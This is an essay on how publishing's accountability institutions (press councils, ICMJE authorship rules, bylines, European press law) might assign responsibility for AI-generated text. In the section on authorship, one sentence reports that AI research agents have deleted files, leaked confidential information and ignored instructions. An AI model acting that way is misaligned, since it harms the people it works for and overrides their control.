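# Editorial accountability institutions as templates for attributing responsibility for AI-generated content

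## How publishing assigns responsibility for a claim

Editorial accountability is the set of rules and customs by which newspapers, journals and other publishers decide who is responsible for a published claim, especially when it turns out to be false. It includes bylines, editing, peer review, corrections, retractions, libel law and press councils. Press councils are bodies, usually voluntary, that rule on complaints against news outlets under a written code. These arrangements developed for human writers, but AI systems now also produce articles, reports, answers and posts. Editors, regulators and philosophers disagree about how far these arrangements can determine who is responsible for machine-generated content, meaning text, images or audio whose wording or form an AI system produced wholly or largely.

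### A false sentence and its consequences

On 15 October 2014 mirror.co.uk, the website of a British tabloid, wrongly reported that a magistrates' court had heard that a woman had partly paid for cosmetic surgery by selling counterfeit hair straighteners. The woman complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a British press council. She said she had paid for the surgery earlier, and that the straighteners came off the market before anyone had bought one. IPSO's ruling 01319-14 (2015) sets out what each party did next.

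The sentence came from a news agency, South West News Service, according to a correction later reprinted in iMediaEthics's *Counterfeit Hair Straighteners weren't sold for Plastic Surgery, 6 Media Complaints*. The newspaper published the agency's copy. IPSO's Complaints Committee traced the lack of care to the agency but held the newspaper responsible for it. The Committee named no reporter and did not order the agency to do anything. The newspaper's publisher matters here because publishers, not journalists, sign the contract that gives IPSO its powers.

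By then the newspaper had changed the article and offered a footnote, based on wording that IPSO's staff had suggested. In March 2015, five months after the complaint, the Committee rejected the footnote because it gave the right version without clearly stating what had been wrong. It ordered a new one and required the newspaper to agree the wording with IPSO in advance. The Committee left the article up, although the woman had wanted it taken down. The Sun, which had made the same mistake, settled with her directly and removed its story. The ruling cost the newspaper no money, but it had to admit the error beneath the article and add that a regulator had ruled on it.

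### The parts of the system

Six things made that outcome possible: a name, a check, a fixed public record, a duty to correct, an outside judge and a sanction.

A name gives readers someone to complain to. In *Publication in a free society*, the media scholar Denis McQuail (2005) treats identifying an author, or someone who stands in for the author, as essential to publication. Without that, readers can call only the publisher to account, and McQuail considers it only sometimes fair to hold the publisher liable instead. In the complaint against mirror.co.uk, the newspaper's own name was enough for the case to go ahead, though a byline would have added a person to question.

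A check gives a second person the power to stop a text before it reaches readers, and it also leaves evidence. *The Editors' Codebook* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026), the handbook to the code that IPSO enforces, says an editor should be able to show that a story is accurate and that the newspaper took care over it, for instance by producing notes. In the hair-straightener case, nobody could adequately explain how a claim that no one had made in court got into a court report, and the Committee treated the missing explanation as proof of carelessness.

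A public record lets everyone argue about the same words. Print created one almost by accident. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, observes that printing fixed editorial choices in time and form and tied an institution's voice to identifiable people. Online, a publisher can change a page without telling anyone, so a footnote that states the original error restores some of the record that print provided. McQuail points out that a published text circulates independently of its author. A publisher therefore cannot undo a publication and has to correct a mistake by publishing again.

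The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full*, in force since January 2025, requires newspapers to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. IPSO's *A question of accuracy* explains that an inaccuracy does not by itself breach the code. The article about the hair straighteners, for example, also treated the woman and her company as interchangeable, although only the company had a conviction. The Committee accepted this because she was the company's sole director.

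Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a political scientist, wrote the definition for European public bodies, but it fits press councils well. Publishing information is not enough to meet it, because a reader who learns of a mistake may have no standing to demand an explanation. The forum must also be able to impose a sanction, even if it never does. IPSO's ordinary sanction is a correction or a published adjudication, and it can dictate where and how prominently either appears. For serious and systemic breaches, it can fine a publisher up to £1 million.

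Some of these parts can work alone and others cannot. Newspapers check copy and correct mistakes without any regulator, and mirror.co.uk amended its article before the Committee ruled. But a correction needs a record to attach to. A judge needs the record to establish what the text claimed, and a named party that is obliged to respond. A sanction needs both the judge and the named party. Most of the system therefore fails without the record or the named party, but it can still function without the check, with more mistakes to deal with afterwards. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) argues that before a scholarly community accepts an AI-written interpretation as settled, it needs an identifiable source, reasons that someone can state, a way for objections to change the conclusion, a route to withdrawal, and a person or explicit structure that bears the consequences.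 The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and comes from the humanities, but its requirements are close to what a press council uses.

### Answering, paying, correcting and being at fault

Publishing separates several kinds of responsibility for a claim. Answerability means that others can ask you to explain and defend the claim. Liability means that the law can make you pay damages for it, withdraw it or face punishment. Whoever controls the page has the duty to correct the claim. Moral blame belongs to someone who did wrong and had enough knowledge and choice to have done otherwise.

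Different parties held these positions in 2014. The newspaper had to explain itself to IPSO and run the correction, while the blame for muddling a court report lay first with someone at the agency. Liability was not at issue in the IPSO case, since a libel claim would have gone to a court under separate rules. McQuail treats answerability and liability as opposed models. Answerability is voluntary, works through dialogue and carries no material penalty, whereas liability is compulsory and adversarial and ends in compensation or punishment. He preferred answerability for most complaints about the media because it threatens free expression less, though he conceded that it may also achieve less. He allowed for arrangements in between, and IPSO looks like one, since publishers can choose whether to join but are bound by contract once they do.

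### The responsibility gap

Blame is what AI complicates most. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias starts from a familiar account in which a responsible person must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and have real alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this account because they behave predictably. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user never agreed to manage explosions. The instructions, whether written or merely understood, mark where control passes from maker to user.

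A learning machine blurs that point. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard each stretch was. It falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on experience the rover gathered after landing. Matthias finds the same loss of control, to varying degrees, across the techniques of his day. Engineers can read and correct an expert system's rules, but they can only probe a neural network with tests, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights. A system that keeps learning in use has to make errors to improve. An autonomous agent acts without human supervision, so its faults may be discovered only much later. He argues that society can either stop using such machines, which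 he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

This argument only partly fits language models. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers, so the rover's problem of learning while it operates is mostly absent, but the problem of opacity fully applies. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which applies the gap to chatbots, notes that engineers can describe a model's general tendencies but cannot easily explain why it chose one word over another. No single developer, designer, platform owner or user controls a specific output, and each can cite the system's complexity to reduce their share of the blame.

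The question of knowledge is harder than Matthias allowed. An editor may know that AI systems fabricate statements, quotations and sources, yet have no warning of a particular fabrication. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because a low error rate does not rule out an error. That seems right for a rover on Mars, but it is less convincing for a newspaper, where an editor who knows that some quotations will be false can telephone the people quoted.

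### Assigning responsibility by role

The main reply to Matthias is that institutions routinely assign responsibility by role, without first finding a person at fault. They had to do this long before AI, because decisions in any large organisation pass through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands and describes four ways to address it. Under corporate accountability, the forum treats the organisation as a single body. Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to outsiders for everyone below, then calls subordinates to account in private. Collective accountability lets the forum pick any member to answer for the whole, and individual accountability judges each person by their actual contribution.

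News publishing relies on the corporate and hierarchical methods. IPSO did not need to find out which editor had read the agency's copy. The press-code database presscouncils.eu lists the British rule, along with rules from other codes, under the principle that editors have ultimate responsibility. Libel law also assigns responsibility by role. Section 1 of Britain's Defamation Act 1996, *Responsibility for publication*, defines an editor as someone responsible for the content or for the decision to publish it. In New Zealand, according to the legal guide Defamation Update, an employer can be liable for an employee's statement without having known about it in advance.

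An editor who prints agency copy is responsible for it because she chose to publish it. She did not choose the words and may have had no reason to suspect a given sentence, but she could have held the story, phoned the court or stopped buying from that agency. An editor with an AI-generated draft is in much the same position. The Editors’ Code of Practice Committee draws that conclusion in one sentence of its handbook, which requires content from an editorial process involving AI to meet the same standards as everything else.

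This deals well with answerability, correction and liability, but less well with blame. Bovens concedes that hierarchical and collective methods raise moral objections once punishment begins, since the penalty may be out of proportion to what the person did. An editor who must approve hundreds of machine drafts a day may become a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for an automated process's failures despite having little control over them. Discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, Matthias remarked that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to supervise it. A newsroom that verifies every sentence of a machine's draft likewise loses much of the time that the machine saved. Sorrentino and colleagues describe how journalists can instead gradually defer to the model's judgement, without anyone having decided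 that they should, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible.

Some philosophers see little harm in cases where nobody can be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault and that society tolerates this if builders have kept the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care over a bridge looks like and nobody has yet settled what it looks like for AI. This objection matters for publishing because the first clause of the Editors' Code is a duty to take care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish gaps in blame from other gaps, such as people being unable to explain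 their own decisions or unaware that preventing harm is their job. Accepting liability for whatever its software writes does not alone enable a publisher to fill either of these gaps.

### Four ways machine-generated text reaches readers

Role-based responsibility rests on somebody's decision to publish, and the ways in which AI text reaches readers differ on exactly that point.

In the simplest case, a person publishes text that an AI system helped to write, such as a news article or a scientific paper. All six parts can be present. The text carries a name and stays on record, an editor or reviewer can check it, and a journal, press council or court can demand a correction and impose a penalty. The check is weaker than for unaided writing, because the named person may know less about where a sentence came from than an author who wrote it alone.

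An organisation may also publish AI text under its own name, with no individual author. There is then a name, a record and at least a court to act as outside judge, with whatever sanction it can impose. But someone checks the text only if the organisation assigns the job, and the organisation has a duty to correct errors under a press code only if it has joined one. Guidelines that a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2023 address news organisations in this position. Under these guidelines, as summarised by Umek (2024) in *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism*, using AI is itself an editorial decision and its output needs editorial oversight. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) takes a similar view from the user's side, arguing that a newsroom that generates drafts with AI makes an institutional choice and is responsible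 for it as an institution.

When an AI company's chatbot answers a single user, the company can be identified, and a court might judge and penalise it. But no editor reads the answer before the user does, and no public record of it exists unless the user makes one, so there is nowhere to attach a correction and no way for one to reach other people who received the same falsehood. The human decision comes earlier, when the company releases the product. Matthias left room for responsibility at that stage. He thought the maker of a learning elevator might not be responsible for one bad stop, but might well be responsible for selling elevators without a proper warning of the danger.

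Finally, an AI agent may post without a person approving each item. The post is a public record, and it may be the only one of the six parts present. Nobody has checked it, and if the account carries no real name, there is nobody to bear the duty to correct, answer to a judge or face a sanction until someone traces the operator. Even a known operator may have had little idea what the agent would publish. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap" of this kind, in which an agent represents a person but acts independently enough to weaken that person's knowledge and control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers harm by an AI that has no identifiable human owner, perhaps because people kept relying on it after its owner had gone.

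## Named authors and why AI systems are refused authorship

Authorship of a scientific paper brings credit, which universities use when they hire, promote and fund researchers. It also brings an obligation to answer for the paper. Researchers tend to want the credit more than the obligation, and journal editors have spent decades writing rules to stop people from taking one without the other. Editors wrote those rules for humans and now apply them to AI systems.

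### Tying credit to accountability

The best-known rules are in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. ICMJE, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, recommends that journals treat someone as an author only if that person has done all of the following:

- contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
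- drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
- approved the final version;
- agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get a proper investigation and an answer.

ICMJE added the accountability condition in August 2013. *Authorship*, an article from a network of journal editors, explains that some authors had been unable or unwilling to respond to inquiries about possible misconduct in their papers, or had denied any responsibility. Under the condition, an author should know which colleague is responsible for which part and have confidence in that colleague's integrity, but need not understand every method. People who meet only some of the conditions, such as someone who only raised the money or edited the prose, belong in the acknowledgements.

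By 1996 Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal JAMA, had proposed a more radical remedy, which he and colleagues set out in a 1997 paper. Journals would list contributors instead of authors and describe what each had done, and each contributor would take full responsibility for that part. At least one contributor would also act as guarantor and vouch for the whole paper. A guarantor had to have contributed substantially and to have organised, overseen and double-checked the project. ICMJE discussed the idea in 1996 but declined to adopt it in full, and critics feared that calling everyone a contributor would make it even harder to tell who was responsible. ICMJE now strongly encourages journals to publish what each author did, but concedes that such lists do not settle how much work makes someone an author.

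The descriptive half of Rennie's proposal survives in NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, a list of 14 roles that became an American national standard in 2022. The definitions, which Dublin Core republishes, separate preparing the initial draft from reviewing and editing it, and include another role for verifying that results can be reproduced. None of the roles is that of guarantor, so a CRediT statement records who did what without requiring anyone to vouch for the whole paper.

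### ChatGPT as a co-author

Several scientific papers named ChatGPT as a co-author soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022 (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026, *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*). Editors' organisations objected within weeks. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued recommendations on 20 January 2023 and revised them that May. The revised version, *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), says that chatbots do not meet ICMJE's conditions for authorship because they can neither approve a final version nor be accountable for it. It adds that a chatbot cannot understand a conflict-of-interest statement and has no legal standing to sign one, that it has no affiliation apart from its developer, and that in most countries an author must be a legal person.

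The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took the same position on 13 February. COPE (2023) held that AI tools cannot take responsibility for submitted work, and that human authors are fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any part an AI tool produced. The ICMJE has the same rule. Resnik and colleagues report that most publishers and journals now prohibit AI authors.

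### ICMJE's rules since January 2026

In January 2026, ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI into a new Section V of its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The opening principles, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, make humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything that AI helped to produce. Authors may not list or cite an AI system as an author. Authors, reviewers and editors who use AI should disclose which tool they used and what they used it for.

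Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors describe in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper itself how they used AI. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with collecting or analysing data or making figures in the methods section. They must be able to say that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in any text or images that AI produced, and they may not use AI-generated material as a primary source. If they hide their use of AI, the journal may have to take corrective action, and in some circumstances may treat the concealment as misconduct.

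The rules for reviewers mostly protect confidentiality. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires them to follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission first, because uploading an unpublished manuscript to an outside system may expose it. Reviewers who do use AI should tell the journal and check that its output is valid.

Editors are supposed to ask authors whether they used AI and expect that some will not admit it. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* treats spelling and grammar checks as generally acceptable, but leaves editors to judge AI-generated content in the context of the work. Journals that use AI for copy-editing should say so in their information for authors. Some journals use it to make podcasts, educational questions or summaries for patients, and ICMJE makes editors responsible for the accuracy of these. Such material may have no author in the ordinary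 sense, so ICMJE assigns responsibility for it to the person who decides to publish it, much as the press codes do with agency copy.

### Does the argument work?

The case against AI authors is that an author must be accountable for the work, and an AI system cannot be accountable for anything. In the 2023 *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, a group of journal editors conceded that this argument may look like settling the question by definition. They accepted that an AI system might one day write as well as a human author, and that AI systems can already give some account of how they produced an article. But in their view, AI systems lack moral responsibility, which only persons can have.

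Resnik and colleagues defend that claim with the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because she cannot act on moral principles. Her parent may be responsible, because the parent had a duty to supervise her. On their account, a moral agent must understand its duty and be motivated from within to carry it out. They see insufficient evidence that current AI systems have what moral agency requires, such as consciousness, a personal history, or emotions like guilt and shame. They also think that only a moral agent can approve a paper for publication, since a system with no values or preferences of its own cannot give valid consent.

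Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set the bar for moral agency lower, but editors don't need to wait for that dispute to end and would be unwise to do so. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, observes that rights and duties in copyright work only if granting or denying them can influence whoever holds them. That seems a better basis for the journals' rule than moral agency. A finding of misconduct can end a researcher's career, and nothing comparable can happen to a language model. Its developer could withdraw it, but the developer would bear the loss. In Bovens's terms, a chatbot can supply the explanation that accountability requires but cannot suffer the consequences. Moruzzi also quotes the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought that texts began to have real authors, as opposed to mythical or religious ones, when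 writers could be punished for them.

The premise that human authors can answer for their papers is weaker. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that many cannot. A statistician on a large medical study may barely understand the hypothesis. In what philosophers call radically collaborative research, no single person grasps both the overall finding and how each component supports it, and some sciences rely on models whose development nobody can now reconstruct. Levy writes that if accountability means being able to vouch for the accuracy of everything, a great many recognised authors fail the test, including some in ICMJE member journals.

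ICMJE's wording could mean only that an author must be able to get a question investigated. Levy considers that too weak a requirement, because a research coordinator who took no part in the science could meet it. But ICMJE's other conditions rule out such a coordinator. An author must also have contributed substantially and have drafted or critically reviewed the paper, and ICMJE explicitly excludes people who gave only general administrative support. Together, the conditions describe someone who took part in the research and will make sure that questions about it get answered, which many members of a large team could do.

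Levy offers journals three options. They could drop accountability and perhaps admit AI systems as authors, or enforce it strictly and demote many humans to a lesser category. Or they could hold each author accountable only for his or her own contribution, which would disturb current practice least and would still exclude AI. Under the third option, nobody is accountable for a fault in how the parts fit together. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, published in March 2026, fills this gap by keeping every author accountable for his or her own part and requiring at least some to ensure that questions about any part get resolved. The second role is close to Rennie's guarantor. Levy has a good case against demanding the same accountability from every author, but it gives journals little reason to list an AI system.

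ICMJE concludes that humans are responsible because a chatbot cannot be. This follows only if somebody has to be responsible, and Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is. Resnik and colleagues admit that universities do not usually hold a lead scientist fully responsible for a student's misdeeds, and that it may seem harsh to treat an AI system's errors more strictly, but they call it morally indefensible to hold nobody responsible. They also tie punishment to something the scientist did. American federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly without meaning to deceive, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to conduct research with AI and not review its output. No institution has settled where recklessness ends and negligence begins in such cases. Still, punishing recklessness is fairer than blaming a scientist for every fabrication, including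 those that a careful check would have missed.

### When the human did little of the work

Readers take an author list as a record of who did the research as well as who is accountable for it, and the ban on AI authors can make that record less accurate. Suppose an AI agent chooses the method, runs the analysis and writes the paper, while a scientist reads the result and suggests small changes. Under ICMJE's conditions the paper has no eligible author, because the agent cannot approve the paper or answer for it, and the scientist, who can do both, has not contributed substantially to the research. If the scientist signs it anyway, the byline credits them with research the agent did.

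Resnik and colleagues answer that scientists should be more involved, from the start and at each important decision, supervising the agent as they would a graduate student. If a project reaches the end without much human involvement, someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce the experiment, though Resnik and colleagues call this less than ideal. Some of that work would improve the paper, and an audit in particular would make the eventual author better able to defend it. But the proposal changes how people do research so that the authorship rules still fit, and scientists would lose some of the speed they use agents for. Resnik and colleagues accept the slower pace, partly because agents have deleted files, leaked confidential information and ignored instructions.

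The problem is smaller where a human designed the study and the AI system only wrote it up. ICMJE lets an author either draft a paper or review it critically, so a scientist who planned the work, critically reviewed the AI system's draft and approved it can meet every condition for authorship without having written a sentence. Scientific authorship has never guaranteed that the named people chose the words. *Owning what one did not make*, a conceptual analysis from October 2026, argues more generally that the same contribution to a creative work may support a claim to have edited it but not a claim to have created it alone.

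In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 copyright case that Moruzzi discusses, an American appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image that listed an AI system as its only author. Moruzzi concludes that some AI output has no author at all. British law avoids that result by treating whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Journals could similarly name a guarantor for an AI-run study without pretending that the guarantor had carried it out. By Rennie's standard, though, the guarantor would need to have contributed substantially and double-checked the project, so someone who merely started the agent would not qualify.

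Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Publishing* that statistics editors debated these questions at a conference in August 2026. All wanted human authors to understand and defend their work, but they disagreed about how much of the thinking authors could leave to AI. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, had reservations about using it to generate research ideas. Jun Yan of the *Journal of Data Science* would allow AI to help with ideas and even proofs because, in his experience, a human still led the process. An audience member asked who should get the credit if an AI system produced correct and creative research, and nobody had an answer. Wang and another editor, Minge Xie, acknowledged that AI might eventually supply a major share of a paper.

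Answerability can fail well before that point. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, described postdoctoral researchers who brought him plausible AI output and could not explain it when he questioned them. They could have signed a paper and promised to answer for it, but they would have struggled to keep that promise. An audience member suggested that journals make authors defend their papers in public. This would test answerability directly, whereas the current rules require only a signature, but Glickman warned that it would penalise people who are not confident speakers.

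### Describing what the AI did

If AI systems cannot be listed as authors, a disclosure has to record their contribution. A typical disclosure reveals very little. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, complains that a statement such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" could refer to a grammar check or to the central argument. Xexéo proposes that authors describe AI's involvement under separate headings, for the whole document or for a single paragraph. The basic version has three headings (form, generation and evaluation), and the extended version adds intent, control and traceability. Separate headings can show combinations that a single scale from "human" to "AI" would hide, such as a paragraph that an AI system wrote and a human checked thoroughly, or an argument that an AI system shaped without supplying any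 of its sentences.

This would partly repair the damage that the ban on AI authors does to the record, because readers could see that the named scientist had reviewed a section and not written it. It is less certain that authors could fill in such a form accurately. One audience member at the editors' discussion had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges while developing a statistical model, and could no longer say which had contributed what. Albert advised reporting exactly that. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, considered details such as the tool, version, prompts and dates essential for evaluating and reproducing research. Resnik and colleagues take a middle position and would require disclosure only when AI use was deliberate and substantial. They also suggest giving research agents tracking numbers, which would help people trace recurring errors without making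 the agents authors.

Yan and colleagues give an example of a workable disclosure in their own article. They name OpenAI's Codex and the month in which they used it, list drafting and thematic organisation among the tasks, and explain that they checked the remarks they attributed to speakers against a transcript. Readers learn that AI helped to write the article and which errors Yan and colleagues tried to rule out.

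Few authors disclose AI use, even when journals require them to. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports on two research letters in JAMA that counted these mandatory disclosures. Roy Perlis and colleagues found that 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025 disclosed AI use. The share rose from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end. Sara Schroter and colleagues found a rate of 5.7% among more than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals between April and November 2024. Most authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing. In the BMJ sample, nearly a third of those who disclosed AI use did not identify the tool.

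Both groups believe the true figure is higher. Schroter and colleagues note that surveys find far more researchers using AI, and suggest that authors either conceal their use or do not know what counts as AI use. The comparison is rough, because a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. Perlis called AI use "absolutely underreported" and said that journals have to trust authors, as they do with other disclosures.

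Software that estimates AI use from a paper's text would not show how many authors break the rules. The publisher Wiley exempts basic spelling and grammar help from disclosure, so a detector could flag a paper whose author had nothing to declare. A detector would also miss AI's help with ideas or analysis if a human wrote the text. Editors also disagree about how well detection will work. Hswen expects journals to get better at it, while Albert expects AI text to become harder to recognise.

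Authors may also fear that disclosure will count against them. In the JAMA sample, disclosure was more common among manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review than among those accepted or sent back for revision. This pattern gives authors who hear of it another reason not to disclose, although it does not show that editors punished disclosure, since the papers may have differed in quality.

### What a newspaper byline certifies

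News organisations have no common definition of an author comparable to ICMJE's. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how two newspapers reached opposite conclusions about similar columns in August 2026. The Financial Times learned that Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, had used AI to condense a longer draft of his column on American tariffs before submitting it. The newspaper kept the column online with a notice above it explaining what had happened and that its editorial code prohibits using AI in the writing process.

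Less than two weeks later, the hedge-fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write a column for The Wall Street Journal criticising a bond buyback plan. He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he told the news site NOTUS. "It's my message." Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, defended him. Gigot judged a column by whether it reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it, and he thought nobody could doubt that this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

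Hausmann would probably have passed Gigot's test, since the AI system had shortened an existing draft, but Druckenmiller would have failed the Financial Times's. The Journal used the byline to certify that the argument belonged to the named person. The Financial Times also used it to certify that no AI system had helped to write the text. Both men could explain and defend their columns, so answerability cannot justify the stricter rule. A better justification is that readers of an opinion column care whose thinking they are reading, and the choice of words is part of the thinking. JAMA draws a similar line. Hswen explained that it lets authors use AI to prepare research papers if they disclose it fully, but prohibits them from drafting opinion articles with it.

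The Journal's position would be stronger if it had disclosed the use of AI. Its readers found out through speculation on social media and an interview in another publication, and it had published no AI guidelines for contributors. A one-line note beneath the column would have let readers decide for themselves whether the use of AI mattered, without weakening Gigot's defence.

### Bylines that lead to nobody

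Hausmann and Druckenmiller were real people who had worked on their columns. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for the Cleveland newspaper The Plain Dealer, discovered that while she was on her honeymoon its website, Cleveland.com, had put her name on a story she had neither written nor reviewed. The website removed her name, called the byline an error and credited the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools to help produce articles that staff then review. ClickOut Media, a company that has replaced journalists with AI on websites it bought, laid off Ben Touati, a writer in Stockholm. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that AI-written articles appeared under Touati's name in the days after he was laid off and later carried someone else's name.

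A false byline like this exposes a real person to complaints about claims she cannot explain and had no chance to stop. To guard against this, the ICMJE advises journal editors to copy all correspondence to every listed author and to get signed agreement from everyone concerned before adding or removing a name. A similar message to Durbin would have caught the mistake before publication.

An author who does not exist can still have a working email address. Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, published large numbers of AI-generated articles under invented names, some with invented credentials, according to an investigation by the technology site Futurism that Tobitt summarises. Its co-owner Justin Brown admitted that this was wrong and said the practice had stopped in May 2026. The staff's collective work now appears under bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Futurism found that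 some of these articles, including personal essays, still seemed to be entirely AI-generated. A team byline can honestly show that an organisation stands behind a news summary, but it makes no sense on a personal essay, because the experiences described must be those of a particular person.

Invented authors also approach editors from outside. Margaux Blanchard, supposedly a freelance journalist, deceived Wired in 2025, and in April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press published a column on the gig economy by another writer who did not exist. Tobitt reports that both came under suspicion over an invoice that did not match the name. The Mississippi column itself had not seemed unusual. Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor, checked the writer's social media links only after the invoice arrived. He found that the links were all dead and that AI had generated the portrait. He replaced the column with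 a notice and, with no author to question, told readers that the mistake was his.

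## The legally responsible editor and the EU rule on AI-generated text

Kevin Edwards chose to take the blame for the Mississippi column, but press law in several European countries requires newspapers to name in advance a person who will answer in court for what they print. In some of these countries, that person is responsible even for articles they never read. Most of these laws date from the nineteenth century, when newspapers rarely named the writers of their articles, so prosecutors often had an offending text but no writer to charge. Courts can face much the same problem with machine-generated text.

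The European Union has applied a related idea to AI. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the EU public on a matter of public interest has had to label it, unless a human reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The older press laws have a long record, and their failures are a fair guide to how the new exception could fail.

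### Who answers for the newspaper

Of the countries discussed here, Sweden concentrates responsibility the most. According to PRV's *Responsible editor*, guidance from the Swedish patent office, the owner of a periodical must appoint a responsible editor who is a human being, lives in Sweden, is at least 18 and is neither bankrupt nor under trusteeship. An owner therefore cannot appoint a company or an AI system. Broadcasters and some websites and databases also need a responsible editor. Under the rules in *Responsible editor* from Mediemyndigheten, the Swedish media authority, the editor must have the power to stop anything from appearing and a practical opportunity to review it first. The editor may delegate the reviewing to staff but remains solely responsible.

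Under France's press law of 29 July 1881, the director of publication is the main defendant for an offence committed in a newspaper, and prosecutors pursue the author as an accomplice. If there is no director or publisher, the role of main defendant passes to the author, then to the printer, then to whoever sold or distributed the paper. A director with parliamentary immunity must appoint a co-director who has none.

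In Germany, the states make press law, and they require newspapers to print the name of a responsible editor, who generally has to be someone the courts can prosecute without restriction. The editor commits an offence by deliberately or negligently failing to keep criminal content out of the paper. Prosecutors therefore usually have to show that the editor was at fault, unlike in Sweden.

Belgium instead holds the author responsible first. Under a constitutional rule dating from 1831, nobody may prosecute the publisher, printer or distributor of a text if its author is known and lives in Belgium. Otherwise liability passes to the publisher, then to the printer and finally to the distributor. The rule protects authors as well as businesses, because a publisher or printer who feared prosecution would have a reason to censor what authors wrote.

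The lack of a human author would make little difference in Sweden or Germany, where the editor's liability does not depend on identifying one. In France, it would only mean that there was no author to hold liable as an accomplice. In Belgium, liability might depend on whether the person who prompted the AI system counts as the author. If a court decided that nobody did, liability would presumably fall first on the publisher.

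Swedish law also uses an ordered list of who is liable, but only for books and other non-periodical printed matter. *The Freedom of the Press Act* (2025), a translation of the constitutional law on printed matter, puts an identified author first, followed by the editor in certain cases, the publisher, the printer and the disseminator. For an unsigned book written by an AI system, liability would probably start with the publisher or, if the court could not identify one, with the printer. If no one on the list is liable, the injured person can still ask a court to confiscate the printed copies or to order the removal of an offending statement from certain databases that the Act covers. These remedies deal only with the text and do not compensate the injured person.

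### A fabricated conviction in a Swedish newspaper

Suppose a Swedish local newspaper uses an AI system to draft court reports, and one draft contains an invented fraud conviction for a named builder. A reporter glances at the draft and sends it to the printer while the responsible editor is asleep, and the builder later complains.

A court must first decide whether the article is an offence. Under *The Freedom of the Press Act*, calling someone a criminal is defamation unless publishing the information was justifiable and the defendant proves that it was correct or that there were reasonable grounds for it. This conviction never happened, so the defence would depend on reasonable grounds. An unchecked draft seems unlikely to provide them, because AI systems are well known to fabricate. If the reporter had telephoned the court and a clerk had mistakenly confirmed the conviction, the defence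 would be much stronger.

The person liable is whoever was on record as responsible editor on the day of publication, or a registered deputy if one was standing in. The reporter who sent the draft to print is not liable for the defamation. *Publications based on crimes*, a study of Swedish law, calls this the principle of sole responsibility. It comes with a principle of exclusivity, under which nobody is liable for a publication unless the constitutional laws specifically provide for it. The AI company would seem not to be liable either, at least for the printed statement.

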